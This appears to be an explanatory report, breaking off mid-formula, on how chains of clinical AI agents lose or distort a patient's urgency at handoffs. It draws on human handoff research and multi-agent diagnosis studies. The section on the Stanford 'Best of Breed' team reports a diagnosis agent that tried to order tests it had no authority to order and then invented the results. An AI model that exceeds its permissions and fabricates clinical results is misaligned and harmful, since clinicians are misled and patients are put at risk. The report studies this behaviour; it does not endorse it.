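# How clinical AI agents lose or distort urgency when they hand patients on

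## The agents, the handoffs and the urgency signal

A clinical AI agent is a large language model that a developer has given a role, instructions and tools, such as access to the patient's record, so that it can work through a task in several steps. Some designers use one agent for a patient's whole visit, while others split the visit among a chain of agents, each of which starts from what the previous one passed on. The transfer between two agents is called a handoff. The term comes from hospitals, where it means passing a patient's information, and responsibility for the next step, from one nurse or doctor to another.

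The receiving agent usually works from a handoff message, a text or data record that takes the place of the full history. A short message can omit or blur how soon the patient needs help. The agent may then write a discharge plan that is sensible given the message but dangerous for the actual patient. The urgency signal is whatever in the record shows how soon someone must see or treat the patient, along with the findings behind it. A chain of agents can lose that signal without producing any error, so the loss is a problem for auditors as well as designers.

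### Three agents and the people around them

The simplest clinical chain has a triage agent, a diagnostic agent and a discharge agent.

| Agent | Receives | Decides | Passes on | Where a human stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Complaint, vital signs, age, history, medicines | How soon the patient needs care | An urgency level and the findings behind it | A nurse takes the measurements and confirms or changes the level |
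| Diagnostic | The triage message, then test results as they arrive | Which conditions are likely, and which tests and treatments come next | A working diagnosis, the results, and a list of results still pending | A doctor examines the patient and signs the orders |
| Discharge | The diagnostic message | Whether the patient can go home, and with what plan | Instructions for the patient and the next clinician | A doctor approves the discharge |

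Published designs add agents, merge them or change their order, and some leave the last column nearly empty. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Interpreting Multivariate Physiological Time Series* (Gabrielli, Velardi and colleagues, 2026) describes Vivaldi, a fuller version for the emergency department. Its triage agent first runs ordinary program code to compute safety measures from the stream of vital signs. A language model then reads the patient's history and medicines and proposes personal warning thresholds, so that someone with long-standing high blood pressure gets different thresholds from someone without it. The safety measures, a text explaining the thresholds and a chart of the vital signs go into a shared memory.

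The doctor agent works from that material and a written summary of the vital signs. Over at most three rounds, it writes a free-text analysis with hypotheses and a provisional plan. A consultant agent criticises each analysis, and a coder agent writes and runs the calculations that the doctor agent requests, such as a search of the last 90 minutes for periods of low blood pressure. The doctor agent scores each new chart from 1 to 10 for relevance and keeps only the top three. A synthesizer agent then writes the final assessment from a set of summaries. It is instructed to preserve the doctor agent's decisions unless it finds an obvious inconsistency. Gabrielli and colleagues compare this to a senior physician validating a junior team's plan.

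Both the pruning and the deference could cause urgency to be missed. If the chart of a brief fall in blood pressure ranks fourth, the doctor agent no longer sees it, though a written summary of any calculation behind it stays in the shared memory. If the doctor agent underestimates the urgency, the synthesizer will tend to repeat the underestimate, because it may depart from the plan only when evidence in the summaries plainly contradicts that plan. These are inferences from the design, not measured failures.

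Vivaldi has no separate discharge agent; the synthesizer's assessment is the closest equivalent. No clinician intervenes between its agents. Regulation ruled out live use, so Gabrielli and colleagues ran the system on de-identified records of past visits. Emergency specialists rated the output in 109 anonymous evaluations.

Designers also choose the order of the stages. *Development of a Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Clinical Decision Support System* (Han and Choi, 2024) describes an older design in which a physician agent and a pharmacist agent run first. A triage agent that can see the diagnosis then sets the urgency level, and a "doctor in charge" agent decides on admission or discharge. In that order, a wrong diagnosis can lead the triage agent to set the urgency too low.

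### How far hospitals use them

Researchers tend to divide the work among several agents. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, reviewed 49 studies from October 2023 to June 2025 and judged that about 82% had fully implemented a multi-agent design. Hospitals have been slower to adopt clinical agents. In an undated Becker's Hospital Review article, online by February 2026, executives of four American health systems described their use of agents, and most of what they had scaled was administrative. Intermountain Health, which runs 33 hospitals, had an agent that sorted over 150,000 computer-support incidents in five months. Eric Shelley, a vice president of information services at Northwestern Medicine, said high-stakes clinical work was "still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth was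 using agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but only in the departments that had tried them.

Other clinical examples include a telephone agent at Duke and a discharge-summary pilot at Stanford. None of the four executives described a chain of agents that carries a patient from triage to discharge, but four is a small sample and their accounts may already be out of date. The most defensible description for late 2026 is that some large health systems routinely use administrative agents, clinical agents handle limited tasks, and the complete chain is still mainly a research design.

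### Urgency and its near-synonyms

Urgency is how soon someone must see or treat a patient before delay causes harm. Clinical notes mix it up with three other things, and a language model that summarises the notes can easily do the same. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the manual for a five-level triage scale used in 94% of US emergency departments, includes cases that show how urgency differs from the other three.

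Severity is how ill or injured the patient is. A health worker who has just pricked herself with a needle may feel well, yet she belongs at level 2, the second most urgent, because preventive treatment has to start in time. A patient with a broken bone may rate the pain 10 out of 10 and still be able to wait, with ice and painkillers, if the nerves and blood supply are intact.

Diagnostic certainty is how sure anyone is of the cause. Suppose a 28-year-old woman whose last period was eight weeks ago has abdominal pain, a pulse of 120 and a blood pressure of 92/50. Nobody knows yet what is wrong, but the cause could be internal bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, and that possibility is enough for level 2. A healthy three-year-old with an obvious sore ear is at level 5. An agent that lowers urgency because the diagnosis is "unconfirmed" has confused urgency with diagnostic certainty.

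A patient's urgency is separate from her place in the queue, which also depends on who else is waiting. If two level-2 patients arrive together and one bed is free, one of them waits, though her urgency has not changed. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that colleagues sometimes press a triage nurse to lower a patient's level because the department is full, and insists that the level reflect only the patient's current risk. A system that both assigns urgency and orders the queue needs to store urgency and queue position separately. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (Gupta et al., 2026) describes a simulated outpatient department in which agents map urgency and reorder the queue, with reassessment every five minutes to catch changes in urgency.

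How a visit ends also doesn't show how urgent the patient's condition was on arrival. Some patients arrive at level 1 with very low blood sugar, recover with treatment and go home the same day.

### The Emergency Severity Index

A nurse using the index answers up to four questions in a fixed order. If the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or substantial intravenous fluids, the level is 1. If the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused, lethargic or disoriented, or in severe pain or distress, the level is usually 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the visit will take, counting laboratory tests as one kind and X-rays as another. Two or more give level 3, one gives level 4 and none gives level 5. The last question is about vital signs. An adult with a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute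 or an oxygen saturation below 92% may move up to level 2.

A downstream agent can therefore infer less from the number than it might seem. The difference between levels 3 and 4 is predicted workload. The index also sets no waiting times, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, so an agent cannot turn "level 2" into minutes without a local rule. A nurse may amend the level before a doctor or other provider has seen the patient, recording what changed, why the level moved and what the nurse did about it. The index's developers did not design it to communicate changes after that point. When a discharge agent receives "level 3", the level describes the patient at arrival, possibly many hours earlier.

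### NEWS2 and an invented patient

The second scale, the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), is for repeated use. It gives 0 to 3 points each to breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure (the upper figure), pulse, consciousness and temperature, according to how far each is from normal. A patient on supplemental oxygen gets 2 more points. The total determines who should respond and how urgently, so an agent needs to alert staff as well as compute the score. A total of 1 to 4 should bring a registered nurse; 5 or 6, an urgent review by a clinician trained in acute illness; and 7 or more, an emergency assessment by a team with critical-care skills. A score of 3 on any one measurement also calls for urgent review, whatever the total.

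A low total score is only weak reassurance. Among 2,003 patients with sepsis (life-threatening organ failure caused by infection), 5.5% of those with a first score of 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5 or 6 and 27.6% of those who scored 9 or above. The Royal College of Physicians excludes children under 16 and pregnant women from the score, and recommends that a clinician's concern override it.

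An invented patient, a 71-year-old woman, has a fever and is confused. Her blood pressure is 86/50 in the ambulance and 112/68 after intravenous fluids. The laboratory has not yet reported her blood lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The points come from the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), assuming that her temperature is between 38.1 and 39.0 °C and that her pulse, breathing and oxygen are normal.

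| Measurement | In the ambulance | After fluids |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 86: 3 points | 112: 0 points |
| New confusion | 3 points | 3 points |
| Temperature | 1 point | 1 point |
| Total | 7 | 4 |

Her total has dropped from the highest band to the lowest, so a program that uses only totals would no longer classify her as urgent. But her confusion alone still scores 3. In *Evaluating risk*, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, asks for a high-priority review in that situation. If the reviewing clinician attributes the confusion to the infection, the flowchart in NICE's *Evaluating and managing risk of severe illness or death* places her at least one risk level above the one her total gives. If nobody knows whether she is usually confused, both the British college and the American nurses' association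 tell staff to assume the confusion is new.

The missing lactate also matters, because NICE's *Managing suspected sepsis* requires the test for patients at high risk, and a value above 2 mmol/L is one of the signs of septic shock, which has an in-hospital mortality above 40%. On the American index, her confusion alone puts her at level 2, and a nurse who judged that she needed immediate fluid resuscitation could have chosen level 1.

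### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means assigning a patient less urgency than their condition warrants, which delays treatment. Over-triage means assigning more, which takes a bed or a doctor's attention from someone who needs it sooner. Experienced nurses make both errors. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which experienced nurses assigned the correct level 59% of the time, and another in which accuracy was about 43% on the high-risk question, the one meant to identify patients like the 71-year-old. People aged 65 and over are more likely to be under-triaged. In one study of abdominal pain, staff under-triaged 52.1% of patients over 80.

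Han and Choi compared their agent system with one emergency physician on 43 simulated cases, using the Korean five-level triage scale. In the 42 cases covered by their published breakdown, the system matched the physician on 30, gave a more urgent level on 11 and a less urgent one on 1. Erring on the side of caution is probably better, but a single rater and so few cases cannot establish an error rate. Triage levels taken from hospital records are also a flawed standard. Gabrielli and colleagues, like others who work from hospital data, scored their agents against these levels, which an agent can match by repeating a nurse's mistake.

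### Loss and distortion

The urgency signal can fail even after correct triage. For example, the triage agent might record everything about the 71-year-old correctly, but the discharge agent might receive the summary "urinary infection, vitals stable".

Part of this is loss, meaning that the signal is absent downstream. The summary omits her confusion, the ambulance blood pressure and the pending lactate test. It also omits her age, which matters a good deal. The summary's four words could describe either a healthy 29-year-old with painful urination and normal vital signs, whom the Emergency Nurses Association places at level 4, or an elderly patient with symptoms of a urinary infection, whom it places at level 2 because the infection may have spread to the blood.

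The remaining failures are distortions, in which part of the signal survives but is altered. "Vitals stable" weakens the signal, because her latest blood pressure became normal only after treatment and one normal reading doesn't show that she is stable. Distortion can also exaggerate urgency, as when "possible sepsis" becomes "septic shock" in the next message and a team rushes to that patient instead of a sicker one. A signal can also go out of date. If an agent copies 112/68 forward for two hours while nobody measures again, the figure is still an accurate record of the old reading but doesn't show her current condition. A lactate result that arrives after the handoff changes nothing unless a person or program is checking for it. Vatsal and colleagues found that about 92% of the systems they reviewed lacked event-triggered activation, the ability to start work when something happens.

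A handoff can also pass on the urgency level without the evidence behind it. If the message contains only "level 2", the receiving agent cannot tell whether confusion, low blood pressure or pain produced it. The agent therefore cannot judge which new finding would justify lowering the level, and may treat a normal blood pressure as sufficient reason to do so.

An auditor can find much of the loss by checking whether the message includes the patient's age, mental state, worst vital signs and pending results. To find distortion, the auditor has to compare the message with the original record, including the times of the measurements, because each phrase may be defensible on its own.

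## What research on human clinical handoffs found

For *ED handoffs* (2011), Maughan, Lei and Cydulka had two trained medical students listen as emergency doctors at a public teaching hospital in Cleveland handed over 992 patients at shift changes. The students compared what each doctor said with the doctor's typed notes and the laboratory results. They counted an omission when the doctor didn't mention a clinically important finding, and an error when the doctor's account differed from the record.

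Omissions were far more common than errors. Doctors left out examination findings in 45.1% of handoffs and misreported them in 13.1%. They left out laboratory results in 29.2% and misreported them in 3.7%. Doctors omitted laboratory results about seven times as often for patients who had spent more than six hours in the department as for those with the shortest stays, perhaps because long-stay patients had more results to leave out. In 7.3% of handoffs, the outgoing doctor said only that the patient would soon go home or move elsewhere. Maughan and colleagues did not follow up with the patients, so they could not tell how many of these omissions caused harm.

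Some of the missing findings bear directly on urgency. At an urban academic hospital, research assistants attended 130 shift rounds, covering 1,163 emergency handoffs, and noted whether doctors mentioned any low blood pressure or low oxygen already in the record. Doctors did not mention low blood pressure for 66 of the 117 patients who had it, or low oxygen for 116 of the 156 who had it. (The published abstract gives the blood pressure figure as 42%, but its counts give 56%.) About one handoff in seven had such an omission, and crowding in the department made no detectable difference.

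*Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* (Kshatri, 2026) describes a patient with sepsis whose blood pressure is normal only after fluids, like that of the invented 71-year-old. If nobody mentions the reading from before the fluids, the ward team may not see why the patient needs close monitoring.

Ambulance crews nearly always pass on a suspected diagnosis, but they often leave out vital signs. In *Prospective Observational Multisite Study of Handover in the Emergency Department*, Ehlers, Seidel and colleagues (2021) observed 721 handoffs from ambulance crews to staff at three German hospitals. The handoffs lasted 71 seconds on average. Crews gave a suspected diagnosis in 95.7% of them, the patient's age in 47.0%, the blood pressure in 44.7%, the time the emergency began in 37.7% and the breathing rate in 12.8%. They reported most vital signs more often for patients going to the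 resuscitation room, so the gaps were larger for patients whose danger was less obvious. Hospital teams therefore often lacked the measurements they needed to question the diagnosis.

Handoffs can also alter information. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* (Perez D'Empaire and Amaral, 2017) distinguishes omitting information from corrupting it, such as when a doctor describes an unclear diagnosis as an established one. Accepting that label from one team to the next creates diagnostic momentum.

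### What senders think they have conveyed

Senders often don't realise that a message has failed. For *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (2010), Chang, Arora and colleagues interviewed paediatric interns at the University of Chicago after handoffs. They asked the intern going off duty to predict what important information the intern taking over would list for each patient, then asked the second intern for the actual list. Over 52 interviews and 72 patients, interns failed to convey the most important item 60% of the time, even though they could consult the written handoff during the interview. They still rated their handoffs highly.

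In Chang and colleagues' study, handoffs successfully conveyed tasks 65% of the time and advice about what to expect 69% of the time, compared with 38% for plain facts about the patient. An urgency signal is often a plain fact, such as "she was confused in the ambulance", so this result gives some reason to attach a task to it.

The 60% figure measures agreement about what mattered most, so a handoff would count as a failure if the intern heard about a fever but thought a pending scan mattered more. The share of important facts that nobody mentioned is therefore probably below 60%. The disagreement still matters for urgency, because a doctor who knows a fact but ranks it low may not act on it quickly.

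Chang and colleagues explain the gap with a theory from the psychology of communication that speakers who understand a case overestimate how much the listener has understood. Keysar, one of the researchers, said in UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital*, "It's very difficult for us to gauge how well we are understood." The interviews fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it against others, such as the listener being distracted.

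### Losses over several handoffs

Most handoff studies cover a single transfer. In *An experimental comparison of handover methods*, Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues (2007) passed the details of 12 simulated patients through five successive handoffs between junior doctors. When the doctors relied on speech and memory, 2.5% of the information remained after the fifth handoff. When they took notes, 85.5% remained, and when they passed on a printed sheet containing all the details, 99% did.

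If the rate of loss was constant, doctors who relied on speech and memory lost about half the remaining information at each handoff, and those who took notes lost about 3%. A 3% loss would be hard to notice in one handoff, but over five it removes about a seventh of the information. The averages also count every fact equally, so a doctor who kept 97% of a patient's details could still have left out the blood pressure.

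This was a small simulation without the pressures of a working ward, but observations in Cleveland were consistent with its findings. Maughan and colleagues recorded 28% fewer examination omissions there when the incoming doctor used the electronic record, and 35% fewer when that doctor wrote notes.

### SBAR and I-PASS

Hospitals have tried to reduce these losses by giving handoffs a fixed structure, such as SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation). Under "situation", the sender says who the patient is and what is happening now, in this case a 71-year-old woman with a fever and new confusion. "Background" covers the relevant history and what has already happened, including the ambulance blood pressure and the fluids. "Assessment" is what the sender thinks the problem is, here possible sepsis with no confirmed source. "Recommendation" is what the sender wants done, for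 instance that someone check the lactate result and watch her blood pressure.

SBAR has no separate part for severity. A careful sender will convey it under "situation" or "assessment", but a sender can fill in all four parts without saying how worried the next person should be. I-PASS has a separate part for severity and adds a step for the receiver.

| I-PASS element | What it contains | For the 71-year-old |
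|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | A category: stable, watcher (a patient who may deteriorate) or unstable | At least a watcher |
| Patient summary | Who the patient is, what has happened, and the working diagnosis | Fever and new confusion; 86/50 before fluids, 112/68 after; possible sepsis |
| Action list | What remains to be done, and by whom | The incoming doctor checks the lactate; the nurse repeats the vital signs |
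| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do if it does | If her blood pressure falls again, call the critical-care team |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver restates the main points and asks questions | The incoming doctor repeats the first blood pressure and the lactate task; the outgoing doctor corrects any mistake |

When severity comes first, the receiver knows how dangerous the situation may be before hearing the details, and the urgency gets across even if someone cuts the conversation short. Synthesis comes last because the receiver can only restate a case after hearing it. The restatement gives the sender direct evidence of what the receiver understood, which the Chicago interns lacked.

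Receivers may rarely repeat information back unless a rule requires it. In Cleveland, receiving doctors repeated details for verification in 6.1% of handoffs. In *Critcomms*, a survey of Scottish ambulance clinicians, 51% said that the people receiving their handoffs read information back. The figures may differ partly because the settings differed, and partly because the Cleveland study counted the behaviour while the survey asked people to recall it.

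The first element has a weakness too, because no field of medicine has an established definition of "stable", "watcher" and "unstable", as Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) note in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*. The team wrote its own criteria for orthopaedic patients. Staff then classed only 1.6% of patients as watchers, which the team thought was probably too few. Unless a hospital has defined "watcher", the sender and the receiver may understand it differently, whereas an early-warning score such as NEWS2 means the same thing to both.

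### The evidence for I-PASS

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS across 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital they measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and then measured again for six months at the same time of year as before. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

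Errors in diagnosis and in history-taking or examination became less common, but the rate of medication errors did not change significantly. Nobody measured whether the handoffs conveyed urgency accurately.

The trial had no comparison hospitals without the programme, so other improvements over the same period could account for part of the drop. A single outside event is an unlikely explanation, because the hospitals started the programme in three waves. Harm that the reviewers judged unpreventable stayed nearly level, at 3.0 and then 2.8 events per 100 admissions, as one would expect if communication had improved and the patients had not changed. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

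The trial cannot separate the effect of the five-part format from the effect of people practising and being watched. The format was one of seven components in the programme. Residents, the doctors in training who gave the handoffs, also attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and had a computer module to study. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback, and a publicity campaign promoted the programme. This limitation matters when designing an agent chain because the format is the easiest part to copy.

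The error counts also depended partly on what staff reported. A research nurse at each hospital reviewed records and orders, gathered incident reports, asked ward nurses about errors and surveyed the residents daily. The residents knew whether they had been through the training, which could have led them to report fewer errors if they believed handoffs had improved, or more if they had learned to spot them. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. They agreed about 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. I-PASS probably did reduce errors on these wards, but the 23% figure is less precise than it looks.

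Later studies provide more evidence on whether staff keep using the format than on whether patients benefit. Stenquist and colleagues introduced an adapted version at two trauma centres, mainly through a template in the electronic record, emailed instructions and reminders. They scored 705 written handoffs and found that eight of nine elements had improved 18 months later, although staff used the contingency plan less over time. Rates of readmission, infection, blood clots and delirium did not differ significantly between the 1,012 patients treated before the change and the 972 treated after it. The comparison may have been too small to detect a benefit, and handoffs are only one of many influences on readmission. A completeness score also does not measure accuracy, as Stenquist and colleagues acknowledge, so a template with "stable" in the severity field scores well even if the patient is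 deteriorating.

In *Effect of a Multispecialty Faculty Handoff Initiative on Safety Culture*, Fitzgerald, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) introduced I-PASS to 567 physicians in 13 divisions of one children's hospital. The main outcome, a staff survey score for handoffs and transitions, rose from 46% to 54%. The score measures staff opinion of handoffs, which may well have been accurate, but it doesn't measure harm.

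*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites more recent research in which standardised handoffs led to lasting improvements in safety and communication across varied settings, but says that their use by more experienced physicians needs further study. Ilan, LeBaron and colleagues (2012) similarly point out in *Handover patterns* that recommended handoff practices rest mostly on expert opinion and on research with trainees. The evidence is weaker still for mnemonics other than I-PASS. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral cite a review that had counted 24 of them by 2009, and describe the results as mostly conflicting or from poor-quality studies.

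### Whether patients do worse after a handoff

*Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* (Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026) examined whether patients do worse after handoffs, as might be expected if doctors leave out so much. The study covered 21,136 emergency visits that ended in admission at five hospitals in Quebec City. Just over half involved a handoff between emergency doctors, and 3,365 involved three or more.

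Before adjustment, 7.8% of patients with a handoff died, compared with 9.4% of those without one, probably because specialists see the sickest patients before a shift ends. Among patients without a handoff, 10.1% had the most urgent triage level, compared with 3.1% of those with one. Adadja and colleagues therefore weighted the visits so that the two groups matched on age, other illnesses, triage level, crowding and several more factors.

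After that adjustment, handoffs were not significantly associated with death, admission to intensive care or length of hospital stay. The estimated risk of death was 11% higher with a handoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% lower to 30% higher. The estimate for admission to intensive care was 6% higher, and hospital stays were an estimated 1% longer.

The result is evidence against a large average effect on admitted patients, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The hospitals did not record handoffs, so Adadja and colleagues inferred them from shift times and could not distinguish careful handoffs from careless ones. They also adjusted for time spent in the department and the wait for a specialist. A poor handoff could lengthen both, so the adjustment could hide some of its effect. Their data include only admitted patients, which leaves out anyone a doctor wrongly sent home after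 a bad handoff. Wrongly sending a patient home is the error that most concerns the designer of a discharge agent.

Handoffs may also help some patients. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral describe a study of one intensive care unit in which patients whose night doctor had not looked after them during the day had more tests and treatment changes overnight, and fewer of them died. The new doctor may have noticed problems that the day team had missed, though one observational study cannot establish that. An overall comparison of death rates combines any such benefit with the harm from lost information, so the difference could be near zero even if handoffs cause both.

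### Widely repeated figures

Papers on handoffs often open with much more alarming numbers. Starmer and colleagues write that miscommunication contributes to two of every three "sentinel events", the most serious incidents reported to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Adadja and colleagues, citing a 2015 article in a Missouri medical journal, attribute to the Joint Commission the claim that failures related to handoffs may be involved in more than half of reported incidents. Ehlers and colleagues write that poor communication was among the most frequent causes of malpractice claims reported to the Joint Commission between 1995 and 2006.

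These versions count different failures and different kinds of events. The two-in-three figure describes incidents that hospitals reported, mostly voluntarily, and one incident can have several contributing causes. It supports the claim that communication problems are common in the serious events reported to the Joint Commission, but it cannot be used to estimate the share of all medical harm caused by communication problems, let alone by handoffs.

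Adadja and colleagues also take a second figure from the Missouri article, that handoff errors account for up to 24% of malpractice claims in emergency departments. The figure probably comes originally from a 2007 study by Kachalia and colleagues, which covered only closed claims alleging missed or delayed diagnoses in emergency departments. Poor handoffs were one of several contributing factors.

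Ehlers and colleagues also repeat the figure of 1,744 deaths caused by communication errors in American hospitals over five years. That total comes from malpractice claims in which communication had failed. The true number could be far higher, because many families never bring a claim, or lower, because a communication failure may not have caused the death in a given case. The direct observations of omitted findings are a better basis for design than any of these totals.

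### What carries over to software agents

None of these studies involved software agents, so applying them to a chain of agents requires inference. Some causes of human error clearly don't apply, such as tiredness at the end of a shift and interruptions from colleagues. An agent that can read the record also doesn't have to memorise it, so the 2.5% figure from spoken handoffs is a poor guide to what an agent would retain. However, doctors' omissions of low blood pressure and low oxygen showed no link with crowding, so a sender under less pressure might still have left them out.

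The risk of losing information through compression applies to AI agents too. Anyone who writes a short message has to leave things out, and can choose the wrong ones. The printed sheet did so well in Bhabra and colleagues' simulation because nobody had to make that choice again at each handoff. A program can likewise copy a blood pressure reading unchanged through any number of handoffs. An agent that rewrites the summary each time is more like the doctors who took notes, though it may lose information at a different rate.

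Receiving agents can also lack context that the sender has, and the problem may be worse for them than for doctors. Two doctors on the same ward can both look at the patient and open the same record, but a receiving agent may have only the message. The Chicago study cannot show whether language models overestimate their readers' understanding as people do, but the sending and receiving agents know different things either way.

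A handoff between agents can also leave it unclear who is responsible. Stenquist and colleagues reviewed 74 safety reports from their orthopaedic department and found that 40% involved a communication breakdown between hospital staff. Confusion over who was responsible for the patient during a transition was among the most common problems. Kshatri recommends that a handoff name each pending test, the reason it matters and the person who will act on the result. The 71-year-old's lactate test needs a named owner even more in a chain of agents, because an agent generally won't notice an unread result by chance, as a ward nurse might.

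People who receive a handoff also ask questions. Receiving doctors asked them in 40.5% of the Cleveland handoffs, often about something the sender had left out, and hospital staff asked them in 74.5% of the German ones. In seven of the Cleveland handoffs, the outgoing doctor gave information about the wrong patient, and the doctors caught the mistake every time before the session ended. A one-way message doesn't allow these questions and corrections. An agent that receives "urinary infection, vitals stable" can find out about the confusion and the ambulance blood pressure only if its designer has given it access to the original record or a way to question the sender.

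## Choosing between one agent and several

A designer can avoid some handoffs by not splitting the work. A single agent that follows the 71-year-old from arrival to discharge can keep the ambulance blood pressure in its context (the text a model reads when producing its next output), so no agent has to summarise the reading for another. Splitting her visit among specialised agents makes sense only if the benefits of specialisation outweigh what is lost in the handoffs.

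### A team built from the best parts

Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested this at Stanford in *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, using the records of 2,400 patients who had come to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The researchers split diagnosis among three agents. One requested examinations, blood tests and scans, another labelled each laboratory value high, normal or low, and a third ranked the possible diagnoses.

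The researchers first had eight models each do all three tasks alone on 1,190 cases, and picked the best model for each task. GPT-4o gathered information most efficiently, GPT-4.1 labelled 85.4% of laboratory values correctly, and Gemini 2.0 Flash diagnosed the most cases correctly (78%). They combined these three models into a "Best of Breed" team, then tested it on another 1,190 cases alongside 25 other teams and the eight single agents.

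| System | Gathers information | Interprets results | Diagnoses | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | 77.4% |
| Best single agent | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.6% |
| Best of Breed | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67.7% |

The team with the best components did worse than seven of the eight single agents. Teams in general had little advantage in diagnosis. They were more accurate in 52.9% of all possible pairings of a team with a single agent.

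In the error analysis, the Best of Breed team's first agent stopped before it had essential information in 7.1% of cases. The missing information was often a scan for a patient with pancreatitis. The diagnosis agent had no authority to order tests, but in 13.9% of cases it tried to order them and then invented the results. The best team invented results in 0.4% of cases. Invented results accounted for 81 of the 174 cases that the best team diagnosed correctly and the Best of Breed team did not.

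Bedi and colleagues' scores suggest that the Best of Breed team did poorly because its information-gathering agent, GPT-4o, missed too many of the recommended kinds of test. It covered 46% of them, while Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 71% in the best team. They chose the gathering agent by dividing its coverage of the recommended kinds by the number of tests it ordered, which favours a model that orders few. They blame poor compatibility between models from different developers, which may format and read information differently. But all seven teams in which GPT-4o gathered the information scored between 67% and 72%, including one that used GPT-4o in every role and so had no mismatch. The diagnosis agent mattered too, since the two lowest of those seven scores came from the teams in which Gemini 2.0 Flash made the diagnosis.

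Every agent received the complete conversation history, so summaries didn't cause these failures. A chain that passes on short messages could have the same problem and also lose information. If the 71-year-old's lactate result is lost, an agent that fills gaps might report a normal value, which would be falsely reassuring.

### What newer models change

The Stanford models belong to the GPT-4o generation, so the 13.9% figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would invent a result. Later evidence on whether teams help is mixed. Gabrielli and colleagues ran Vivaldi, their team of emergency-department agents, on newer models including GPT 5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared it with the same models answering a single prompt without tools.

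For Claude and Gemini, classed as "thinking" models because they reason at length before answering, clinicians' relevance ratings fell from 95.5 to 81.0 out of 100 when the models worked as a team. Their accuracy on the Emergency Severity Index rose slightly, from 61.0 to 64.6 on F1, a score that counts both missed and mistaken assignments. The other three models improved much more, from 40.7 to 65.4. The models recognised none of the patients at level 1, the most urgent, with a single prompt, and 30% as a team.

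That is a real gain for urgency, though the team still missed most of the sickest patients. It isn't clear that dividing the work produced the gain, because the team could run program code and the single-prompt models could not. The team also used 13 to 38 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review, describes a similar trade-off in a benchmark of general clinical agents, where accuracy rose by 0.5% to 8.9% with 10 to 100 times the tokens, and none of the gains were statistically significant.

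### Many patients or many steps

*Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mount Sinai in New York, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave agents between 5 and 80 tasks at once, which involved finding research abstracts, extracting facts from discharge notes and calculating drug doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or an orchestrator (a controlling agent) sent each task to a separate worker with one tool, then collected the answers.

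On average across models, the team's accuracy fell from 90.6% with 5 tasks to 65.3% with 80, while the single agent's fell from 73.1% to 16.6%. GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest model, did much better than average. Its team fell only from 96% to 91.4%, though its single agent fell from 96% to 33.9%. Some of the drop among the weaker models came from large batches that failed early and returned no usable answer.

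The two studies are compatible because their tasks differed. At Mount Sinai, no worker needed another's answer. Calculating one patient's dose, for example, did not depend on an abstract that another worker had found. There were therefore no clinical handoffs where information could be lost, and separate contexts kept unrelated tasks from interfering with each other. In the Stanford study, each diagnosis depended on what an earlier agent had gathered for the same patient.

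A department with 80 patients therefore has good reason to give each patient a separate agent, but the Mount Sinai result does not support dividing one patient's triage, diagnosis and discharge among several agents. The result is also only indirect evidence about urgency, because Klang and colleagues tested small, well-defined tasks, not clinical judgement.

### The cost of starting from a summary

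Even with only one patient, an agent can become more likely to make errors as its context grows. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) calls this added chance of error the "attention tax" and gives a mathematical model of the trade-off between it and the "handoff tax". The handoff tax is what an agent loses by starting from a summary instead of the full history, minus what it gains from having less to read.

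They measure both in the same unit. If a step fails with probability ε, its loss is −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when failures are rare. Losses in this unit add up over successive steps. To find the handoff tax, a tester runs the same stretch of work twice, once from the summary and once from the full history:

h = G_M − G_H + A

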